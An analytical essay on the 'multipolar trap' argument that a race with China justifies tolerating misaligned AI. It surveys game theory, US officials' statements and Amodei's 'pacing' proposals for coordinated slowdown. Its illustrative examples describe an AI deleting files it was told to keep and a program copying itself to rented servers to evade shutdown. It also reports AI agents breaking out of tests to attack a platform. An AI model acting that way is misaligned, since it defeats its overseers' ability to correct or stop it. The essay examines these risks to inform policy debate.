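# The multipolar trap argument: does a race for more capable AI justify tolerating misaligned AI?

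## What the argument says

According to the multipolar trap argument, a country or company is justified in tolerating an artificial intelligence (AI) system that disobeys its makers if the system keeps it ahead of a rival, because whoever stops to fix the problem loses the lead to someone who does not stop. In American debate, the rival is usually China.

A mild version of the view is official policy in the US military. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy memorandum telling senior leaders of the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the department issued three memoranda that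 day and that Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January.

Hegseth did not define "alignment", which is a broad term. A model that sometimes ignores a request for brevity is imperfectly aligned, and so is one that resists being switched off. How much misalignment a reader accepts by agreeing with his ranking depends on which kind he meant.

### Misaligned AI and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend or authorise. Suppose someone asks an office assistant program to free up space on a shared drive but leave the tax records alone, and it deletes them anyway because they are the largest files. The user restores the records from a backup and takes away the program's permission to delete files.

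Loss of control happens when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Suppose a firm lets a program pay its suppliers, and the program starts paying invoices that the accountant rejected. The accountant cancels its password, but the payments continue because the program has already copied itself to rented computers and set up its own access to the bank. Paying the rejected invoices was misalignment, and the firm has lost control once cancelling the password no longer stops the payments.

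"Misbehaviour" covers both cases and everything between them. A system may ignore an instruction, hide that it did so, work around a block, use access that nobody gave it or, at the far end, escape correction altogether. The damage tends to grow along that range, but more importantly, people lose the ability to undo it. The user with the shared drive can tolerate the assistant's habits now and change that decision next week, while the accountant no longer has a choice.

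### The multipolar trap

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gives up something all of them value, because rivals overtake whoever keeps it. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), where the god Moloch stands for incentives that drive people to an outcome none of them wants. One of his examples is a lake full of fish farms, which he had worked out in an earlier text, later reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

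A thousand competing farms, each owned by a different company, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then one owner, Steve, unplugs his filter. He now earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, and others start to copy him. Once 400 farms have unplugged, Steve earns $600, less than when every farm filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300.

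An owner who has unplugged his filter would lose money by plugging it back in. When *k* other farms are running without filters, an owner earns 700 − *k* dollars a month with a filter and 999 − *k* without one, so unplugging adds $299 a month whatever the others do. Yet once more than 300 farms have unplugged, even the unfiltered ones earn less than the $700 they started with. A voluntary pact has the same problem, since each owner does best when the others sign and he does not. Alexander's real-world example is the northern cod fishery off Canada, which collapsed after environmentalists warned that it would. The fishermen were worried too, but none of them wanted to catch less while competitors caught the fish they left.

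In the AI version of the lake example, the time a developer spends making a system obey takes the place of the filter. According to the forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, competitors in an arms race become willing to skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

In game theory, a two-player version of the trap is called the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one about a defence minister negotiating with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both states keep to a verifiable limit, they stay at rough military parity. If only the minister's state accelerates, it gains a decisive edge, which is the minister's best outcome. If both accelerate, both pour resources into a dangerous arms race.

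The table shows the same structure for two AI powers, A and B. Each cell lists the outcome's rank for A, then for B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still do better by racing.

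In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry. This game swaps two of the rankings, so that mutual restraint is now 4 and racing alone is 3, and each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt (which it calls a "trust dilemma") because superintelligence is so dangerous. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same ranking for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.

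How much A must trust B for restraint to make sense depends on the stakes. If the ranks are treated as amounts, purely for illustration, and *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B restrains itself, then restraint brings A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4, the threshold falls to one third.

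*GT-HarmBench* treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and two countries may well be playing both games at once. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, objects that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, since people mostly deal with each other repeatedly, which favours cooperation. That is a fair point about fisheries and trade, but it is weaker for a contest where one victory might be final, because the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner.

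In both games, though, racing is the better response to a rival who is certain to race, so which game applies matters only while the rival might still choose not to.

### The argument in steps

In the voice of a government that accepts it, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rival is building the same kind of AI that we are.
2. Being first matters greatly.
3. Fixing misalignment costs time.
4. The rival will not wait while we fix ours.
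5. A rival's victory would be worse than the risk of our own AI misbehaving.
6. Therefore we should tolerate the misbehaviour and carry on.

Premise 2 can mean several things. In its most ambitious version, the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that people tend to conflate: that an AI conferring such an advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can build it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that racing for it remains the best option after rivals have reacted. Mateusz observes that most of the debate is about the last claim and assumes the other three. If being first brings only money and prestige, a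 country can lose the race and recover, which makes premise 5 much harder to defend.

Premise 3 is easy to accept, but it proves little without an estimate of how long the repair would take compared with the lead, the time in months by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's. A country that is twelve months ahead and needs three to fix a fault will still be nine months ahead, with a system that works. The conclusion follows only if the repair would use up the lead or leave too little of it to matter much. Mateusz recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related point about regulation at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, warning that slowing American industry could let China or someone else make faster progress. The warning did not include an estimate of how many months of delay any particular precaution would cause.

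Premise 4 leaves open why the rival will race. It may race whatever anyone else does, or it may race because it sees the other side racing. Mateusz finds the first claim common among advocates of racing, who use it to set diplomacy aside. Mateusz worries that an American crash programme could cause the race it was meant to answer.

Premise 5 weighs an outcome against a risk, so it needs probabilities as well as a ranking of how bad the outcomes are. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing for a repair would raise the chance of a rival's victory by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of losing control by 5. Carrying on would then be better only if losing control were less than four times as bad as the rival's victory. Someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should pause, even if they fear the rival as much as anyone does. It is also a mistake to measure success by the gap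 between the two sides because, as Mateusz points out, an arms race can leave both countries worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if one gains power over the other.

### Weak, middle and strong forms

People use this argument to justify different things. The weak form is that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment, so less testing is acceptable. Hegseth's sentence is an example. This form depends mostly on premise 3, because testing takes time, and on premise 4, because a delay would do no harm if the rival had also stopped. It needs only a mild version of premise 5, in which the rival's victory could be a bad setback rather than a catastrophe, because nobody has yet caught the system disobeying.

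The middle form is the claim that an AI already known to disobey should still be developed and used, because stopping would let the rival overtake. This is the version in the numbered list, and it needs every premise. Premises 3 and 4 are the most open to doubt. They require that the repair take longer than the lead allows and that the rival keep advancing in the meantime. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the disobedience won't become too severe for people to correct. Someone who holds the middle form accepts some risk of losing control but does not want to lose it.

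In the strong form of the argument, it is better for one's own side to build an AI it does not control than for a rival to build one it does. This claim depends almost entirely on a harsher version of premise 5 than the one in the list, because it treats loss of control as certain rather than as a risk. The comparison does not depend on premises 3 and 4, though a government would need them to use it as a reason to race. Anyone who accepts the strong form has to believe that a future under the rival's government would be worse than a future under an AI that nobody controls, and it is unclear in what sense such an AI would still be "one's own".

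A good case for the weak form of the argument gives little support to the strong form. A defence department might skip a month of tests on a logistics program without harm, but that would be no reason to prefer an uncontrolled American AI to a controlled Chinese one.

### Explaining a race and justifying it

The trap is primarily an explanation of behaviour. Steve unplugs his filter because doing so earns him an extra $299 a month, but Alexander did not conclude that Steve was right to do it. His remedy was for someone to become King of the Lake and force every farm to filter, and he thought the Canadian government should have set strict quotas for cod. A reader can accept every step of his account and favour enforcement.

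*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has the same gap, because its formula has no term for the harm that a misaligned AI does. The formula scores a country's security as the country's own AI capability minus the rival's capability, multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, both countries cut that work to the bare minimum, which the paper places below the level that would be best for everyone. This may be right as a prediction, but a government that cited it as a reason to race would be arguing in a circle, since it would have assumed from the start that its own AI's misbehaviour does it no harm.

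The explanation still bears on what a government ought to do. If a country's restraint would only change who wins, its defenders need to explain what the restraint is for. The trap is also a reason to expect that a rival will not wait, so it supports premise 4. It does not support premise 5, because the numbers in a game table are judgements that somebody made before the game began. If a government ranks a race that ends in loss of control below defeat by its rival, the 1 and the 2 in the table change places, and racing is no longer the better reply even to a rival who races.

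The lake analogy also differs from a race between two countries in one respect. One owner among a thousand changes everyone's income by only a dollar, so his filter makes almost no difference. In a race between two countries, each government's choices greatly affect the other's situation, and each watches what the other does. Mateusz's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. After the United States had shown what the weapon could do, the Soviet Union built its own.

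## The case for accepting imperfect alignment to stay ahead

Politicians, officials and investors make this argument more often than scholars do, mostly in interviews, social media posts and orders to subordinates. Hegseth's memorandum is the most detailed official statement of it.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth tells the Department of War that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He orders seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and wants each demonstrated with real users within six months. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Hegseth asks for speed in both projects, although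 a mistake in the kill chain could kill the wrong people and a mistake by a drafting tool might only waste an afternoon.

He also wants AI companies to get their newest models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for what the department buys. The rule limits the time the department has to find faults that the company missed or that matter only in military use. It doesn't shorten the company's own testing before release, because the 30 days start only then.

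A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any department requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth wants blockers removed in areas including testing, evaluation and certification. Officials are to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". During a war, people die because of delays, so a commander may sensibly issue a radio that fails one time in twenty. In peacetime, the harm from delay depends on whether a war comes and whether the delayed system would have mattered in it. A military does have to build its advantage before the fighting starts, but that is a reason to estimate the harm from delay. Hegseth estimates neither that harm nor the risk of waiving requirements.

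Hegseth may not mean disobedient AI when he writes "imperfect alignment." Elsewhere he describes his strategy as "aligned" with the president's AI Action Plan and asks for existing guidance that "aligns" with his directives, and both times he means agreement between policies. His sentence about imperfect alignment comes in a paragraph on how quickly the department learns and fields new systems, so he could be telling officials not to wait until every office agrees.

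In a passage on "Responsible AI", Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers' usage policies rule out lawful military uses. Contracts must permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. An AI company would call some of what he wants removed alignment work, but he wants it removed so that models obey their military users more closely.

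The technical meaning still seems most likely, since the subject is AI and he is comparing risks. But even without that sentence, the memorandum supports the weak form of the argument, because the waiver board and the 30-day rule trade testing for speed. The middle form would have officers keep using a system that has started to ignore orders, and nothing in the memorandum instructs them to do that.

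### Vance, Sacks and Trump

In an interview that RealClearReligion (2025) carried on 21 May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the US government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would then be enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI "czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against an agency that would approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. On his figures, a month's delay would use up between 11 and 17 per cent of the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America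 Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, a month's delay would use up between 4 and 8 per cent.

Sacks thinks Americans are the main threat to their own lead in AI. At Davos in January, he called the fear of AI catastrophe a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for web programming, and Sacks used the result to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

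On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

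A day later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, put Trump on speakerphone at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the fear of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he also said "we have to be careful", but that being careful did not mean stopping an industry.

Trump, Sacks and Vance have all questioned the motives of the companies asking for rules. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them, and that Sacks suspected Amodei of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that protect established firms from newcomers. Vance called the companies' pleas "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Tribune's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*.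 They may be right about the motives, but the companies' warnings could still be true.

By November Trump had softened. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on the 8th, Douthat reminded him that some heads of AI companies put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump answered that the risk was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it. He said he had told the head of one large AI company to be ready to go to prison. He added that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

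### Andreessen and Aschenbrenner

Two longer essays had already set out the reasoning behind these remarks. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI is software that people write, own and control. He said it has no wishes of its own, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. He thought the greatest danger was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and use it for authoritarian control, so he urged American companies to build AI as fast as they could.

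Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with Andreessen in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay ahead, but disagreed about the danger. He expected AI systems to become able to do AI research, perhaps by 2027, and then to make a decade of progress in about a year. A country with a small lead at that point could gain military technology that its rival could not resist. Aschenbrenner thought the problem of controlling such systems was solvable but not yet solved, and that failure could be catastrophic. He wanted a comfortable lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety.

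These statements contain four reasons for putting speed ahead of alignment.

### A lost lead may be permanent, while a fault can be patched

Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty model does 10 units of damage a month for the three months its makers need to repair it, while losing the lead to China would do 1 unit a month forever. The fault does 30 units of damage in total. Losing the lead does as much after 30 months, and the damage continues to grow. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premise that a few months could settle the contest permanently has reason to tolerate many ordinary faults. Sacks has made a milder version of the claim. He told a Washington conference in June 2025 that the repercussions of losing would be significant, MeriTalk reported.

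Including probabilities changes the result a lot. If waiting for the repair raises the chance of losing the lead by only ten percentage points, the expected harm from waiting is a tenth of a unit a month, which takes 25 years to add up to the damage from the fault.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, reject the assumption that people will be able to repair the fault. Their book's website says, under the heading *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, that partial alignment is still likely to end in catastrophe, whether progress is fast or slow. This is a response to the hope that AI will improve step by step, so that people can correct it at each step and alignment need never be perfect.

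Supporters of the view can reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, while Hegseth is buying models sold this year. Companies patch those models, and a department that can install a new model within 30 days can install a repaired one just as quickly. This is a good reply for current systems, but it also removes the reason to think the lead is about to become permanent, because current systems haven't made any lead permanent. Kimi K3 alarmed Sacks because a laboratory that had been behind reached the top of a leaderboard, which is evidence that a country can lose first place and win it back.

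In Aschenbrenner's argument, a lead becomes permanent only when AI starts to do the research. Faults are hardest to patch at that point, because the faulty system is helping to build its successor. The case for accepting imperfect alignment assumes that a lead can be permanent while faults can be fixed later, so it requires a period when the lead is already decisive and the faults are still reversible. Such a period may exist, but none of the argument's proponents has shown that it does.

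### Use reveals faults that tests miss

Hegseth promises continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from users "within days not years". Field use gives more chances to find rare faults than laboratory testing does. If a model ignores an instruction once in every 100,000 tasks, a laboratory that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. If the three million people with access to GenAI.mil each set the model one task a day, it would happen about thirty times a day. Opponents of a pause add that if nobody may build new models, alignment researchers can only test their ideas on old ones.

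But when faults are found through use, they do damage first. That is tolerable when the damage is a bad summary, but much less so in Agent Network. Someone also has to notice the fault. In the unclassified text, Hegseth orders measurements of how fast the department fields its systems, how much people use them and what they do for the mission, but not a count of the times a system disobeys. A system that hides what it has done could escape detection by a million users as easily as in a laboratory. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's platform in the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed further breakouts, some only after outside researchers had found them, as IBTimes UK notes.

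The administration has begun to consider how AI safety incidents should be reported. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said at the launch of Hegseth's strategy that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By November 2026 he was also vice chair of Trump's AI task force, where he discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. The task force was looking for ways to let banks, energy firms and emergency services disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of being sued, but the administration had not made any of this reporting compulsory. If such reports become routine, the case for learning from use will be considerably stronger.

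The argument also favours releasing a model in stages more than releasing it quickly. A department could give a new model to ten thousand office staff for a month and still see about three rare faults before using it with any weapon.

### The leader sets the standards

Trump's claim that winning would help deal with the risks makes most sense as a claim about influence. If most of the world runs on American chips and models, American companies decide which safeguards are built in, and other countries have to adapt to them. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that officials measure success by market share. Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks, defended selling American chips to China by arguing that each sale takes revenue from Chinese firms such as Huawei and so slows their progress.

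However, a company can win customers without being first to release each new model, so gaining market share is a weak reason to skip a month of tests. A reputation for disobedient models might even drive customers away. Market share also has little effect on China, the one country the argument is about. According to Axios, Beijing had just told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

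It is also unclear which standards the leader would set. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "some bad elements" which people must manage carefully, but that the United States would oppose "globalist regulation" of any kind. Supporters of the argument can answer that standards spread through products as well as treaties, and Sacks does want a single federal rulebook to replace state laws. Still, if a country stays ahead by waiving its own requirements, it will spread that practice until it writes better rules.

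### A rival would field an equally faulty system anyway

"If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told Douthat in November, adding that China had no guardrails. On this view, if the United States held back, the world would still get a dangerous AI, but from China.

The conclusion does not follow even if China is certain to go ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that an American system and a Chinese one would each have a 10 per cent chance, the figure Douthat mentioned, of causing a worldwide catastrophe, independently of the other. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if both are in use, and 10 per cent if only the Chinese system is. American restraint would therefore cut the total risk by nearly half, though the remaining risk would still be serious.

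Supporters reply that the American system would also be a defence. Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reports Sacks's warning in May 2026 that Chinese models could have advanced cyberattack abilities within six months. A country under attack by such models would want an equally capable one to find and fix the weaknesses in its networks. This argument is strong for ordinary cyberattacks, but it fails for catastrophic risk if the two systems are equally faulty. Even if the American system made the Chinese one completely harmless, it would still carry its own 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the total risk would be no lower than with the Chinese system alone. Supporters therefore have to show either that the American system would be safer than the Chinese one or that a Chinese victory would itself be terrible enough to outweigh any added risk.

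The argument is even weaker for lesser faults. If China's army installs software that ignores orders, that is a problem for China's army, and the United States gains nothing by installing software with the same fault.

Douthat also disputed the premise, pointing out that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. According to Lautier, Trump replied that in China whatever President Xi Jinping says is law. If so, Xi could halt a Chinese laboratory more easily than Trump could halt an American one, though he might not choose to.

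### Who holds which form

Andreessen denies the danger outright, as Trump did in September. People who think AI cannot have aims of its own are not knowingly tolerating misalignment. They see themselves as holding the weak form at most, since they believe that skipping a test gives up almost nothing. Their view depends on AI being harmless, and the race matters less to it than they suggest. If AI were as harmless as Andreessen says, there would be little reason to delay it even without competition from China.

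Sacks's position is harder to classify. In June he said there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but he also described Anthropic's model Mythos as being on the level of a cyber weapon and said he was open to evidence of other problems. The day after Amodei's appeal, he wrote that if a company found its unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, he supported its decision and it needed nobody's permission. Someone who held the middle form of the argument would have told the company to keep going. Sacks objects to the government imposing a delay on everyone. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, similarly said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and that the companies could regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Johnson's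 remarks alongside those of Chinese experts who saw the same wish to contain China in Amodei's appeal and in the opposition to it.

Vance said in September 2026 that there were "obviously" risks and that the administration was also worried about the matters raised by the proposals for a pause, but he wanted the country to "stay ahead of the curve". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the laboratories should answer for what they create and that staying ahead of China was important. Both men rank the danger below the race and support the weak form of the argument, as does Hegseth if he meant "alignment" in the technical sense. Vance's 2025 answer to Douthat goes a little further, because the question was about an AI that was already getting out of control. Vance said he did not know whether the country could pause, which left the middle form open without endorsing it.

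Trump comes closest to the middle form. When he said that being careful did not mean stopping an industry, the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. But when Douthat asked him in November whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable instead of saying yes, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His administration has not followed the middle form consistently either. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration feared misuse more than disobedience, but it would have left the models on sale if it had thought that no fault justified a delay.

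Aschenbrenner takes misalignment more seriously than any of them and wants the lead partly to deal with it. He is better described as an advocate of using a lead for safety work than as someone who accepts imperfect alignment.

None of these people has said that an uncontrolled American AI would be better than a controlled Chinese one. Vance's fear of enslavement is a judgement about a Chinese victory, and he did not compare that with a future in which nobody controls the AI. Some people outside government do accept that AI will displace human control. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. His view is not the strong form of the argument, though, because it doesn't favour any country. Someone who would welcome AI as humanity's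 successor has no obvious reason to mind if a Chinese laboratory builds it first.

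## The case for staying ahead and spending the lead on safety

Some people who take misalignment seriously still want the United States to stay ahead of China. They think the United States should widen its lead and then use some of it to slow down, so that safety work can catch up. Aschenbrenner argued for something like this in 2024, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei developed the idea in two essays in the autumn of 2026.

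Amodei calls the slowdown "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can do both, which makes them worth studying. He believes that if companies spent one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for longer testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens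 inside a model.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later supplied some evidence of the speedup. After Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

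The other development was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A defender of the middle form of the multipolar trap argument could point out that nobody was hurt. Amodei agrees, but he expects the damage to grow with the models' abilities even if their misalignment gets no worse. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a fault that a company tolerates because it does little harm today will do far more harm next year.

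### Three stages of coordination

In Amodei's first stage, each leading company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. This has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon promised the same, as the blogger Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

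Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. In the meantime, he would have companies start with voluntary standards, because AI moves faster than legislation.

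The last stage is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Agreements could range from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI, such as making bioweapons, to a full pause. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the options in between include testing models for acute risks, creating a global standards body and limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei insists that any agreement must either come with strong verification or be so limited that breaking it would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

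The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify the speed limit. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

In Alexander's lake analogy, AI developers are the fish farms and safety measures are their filters. The evaluators inspect these measures, and the agreement among democracies requires every developer in those countries to use them, but it does not cover Chinese developers.

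### No slower than the lead allows

Because China might not join, Amodei argues that the democracies should slow down by no more than the lead American companies hold. He writes that "if we slow down by more than this amount", projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, quotes this passage at the start of a critique from December 2026.

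If a country works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months while its rival carries on unchanged, it loses (1 − *s*)*T* months of its lead. Working at half speed for a year therefore shortens the lead by six months. The country gains the same amount of time for safety, because it reaches any given level of capability six months later than it otherwise would.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but he said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as WPXI reports. If China doesn't slow down, the lead allows a delay of a year at most, and using all of it would leave the two countries level.

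So either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too. To widen the lead, Amodei would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect models from theft. He would also prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic had already made a similar case in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies' main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

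NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains why slowing China is difficult. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on Chinese components. Timing is also a problem. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks his measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, but the botnet he fears could arrive within a year.

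Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks even a much longer lead would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. The two disagree about how long alignment will take, and therefore about whether to try the deal or the lead first.

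### The November essay and Anthropic's own steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would make pacing compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety.

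Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says the combination is close to a licence to train. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, though smaller-scale research continued.

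Lifland's group estimated how long these measures would delay automation. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic repeated it with each new model, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement happens only once, while other research continues, and its estimated effect is a delay of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are medians from wide distributions.

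Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt the last of these. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why Amodei believes Anthropic would notice if it were wrong and would then stop.

The promise to stop can also conflict with the rule about the lead. Suppose the lead runs out and Anthropic still cannot align its newest model. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have to stop and accept that China may overtake it. But under the rule, American companies should not slow down any further, so a company that follows it ends up accepting the middle form of the multipolar trap argument, though later than Trump or Sacks would have.

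### Safety policies that depend on competitors

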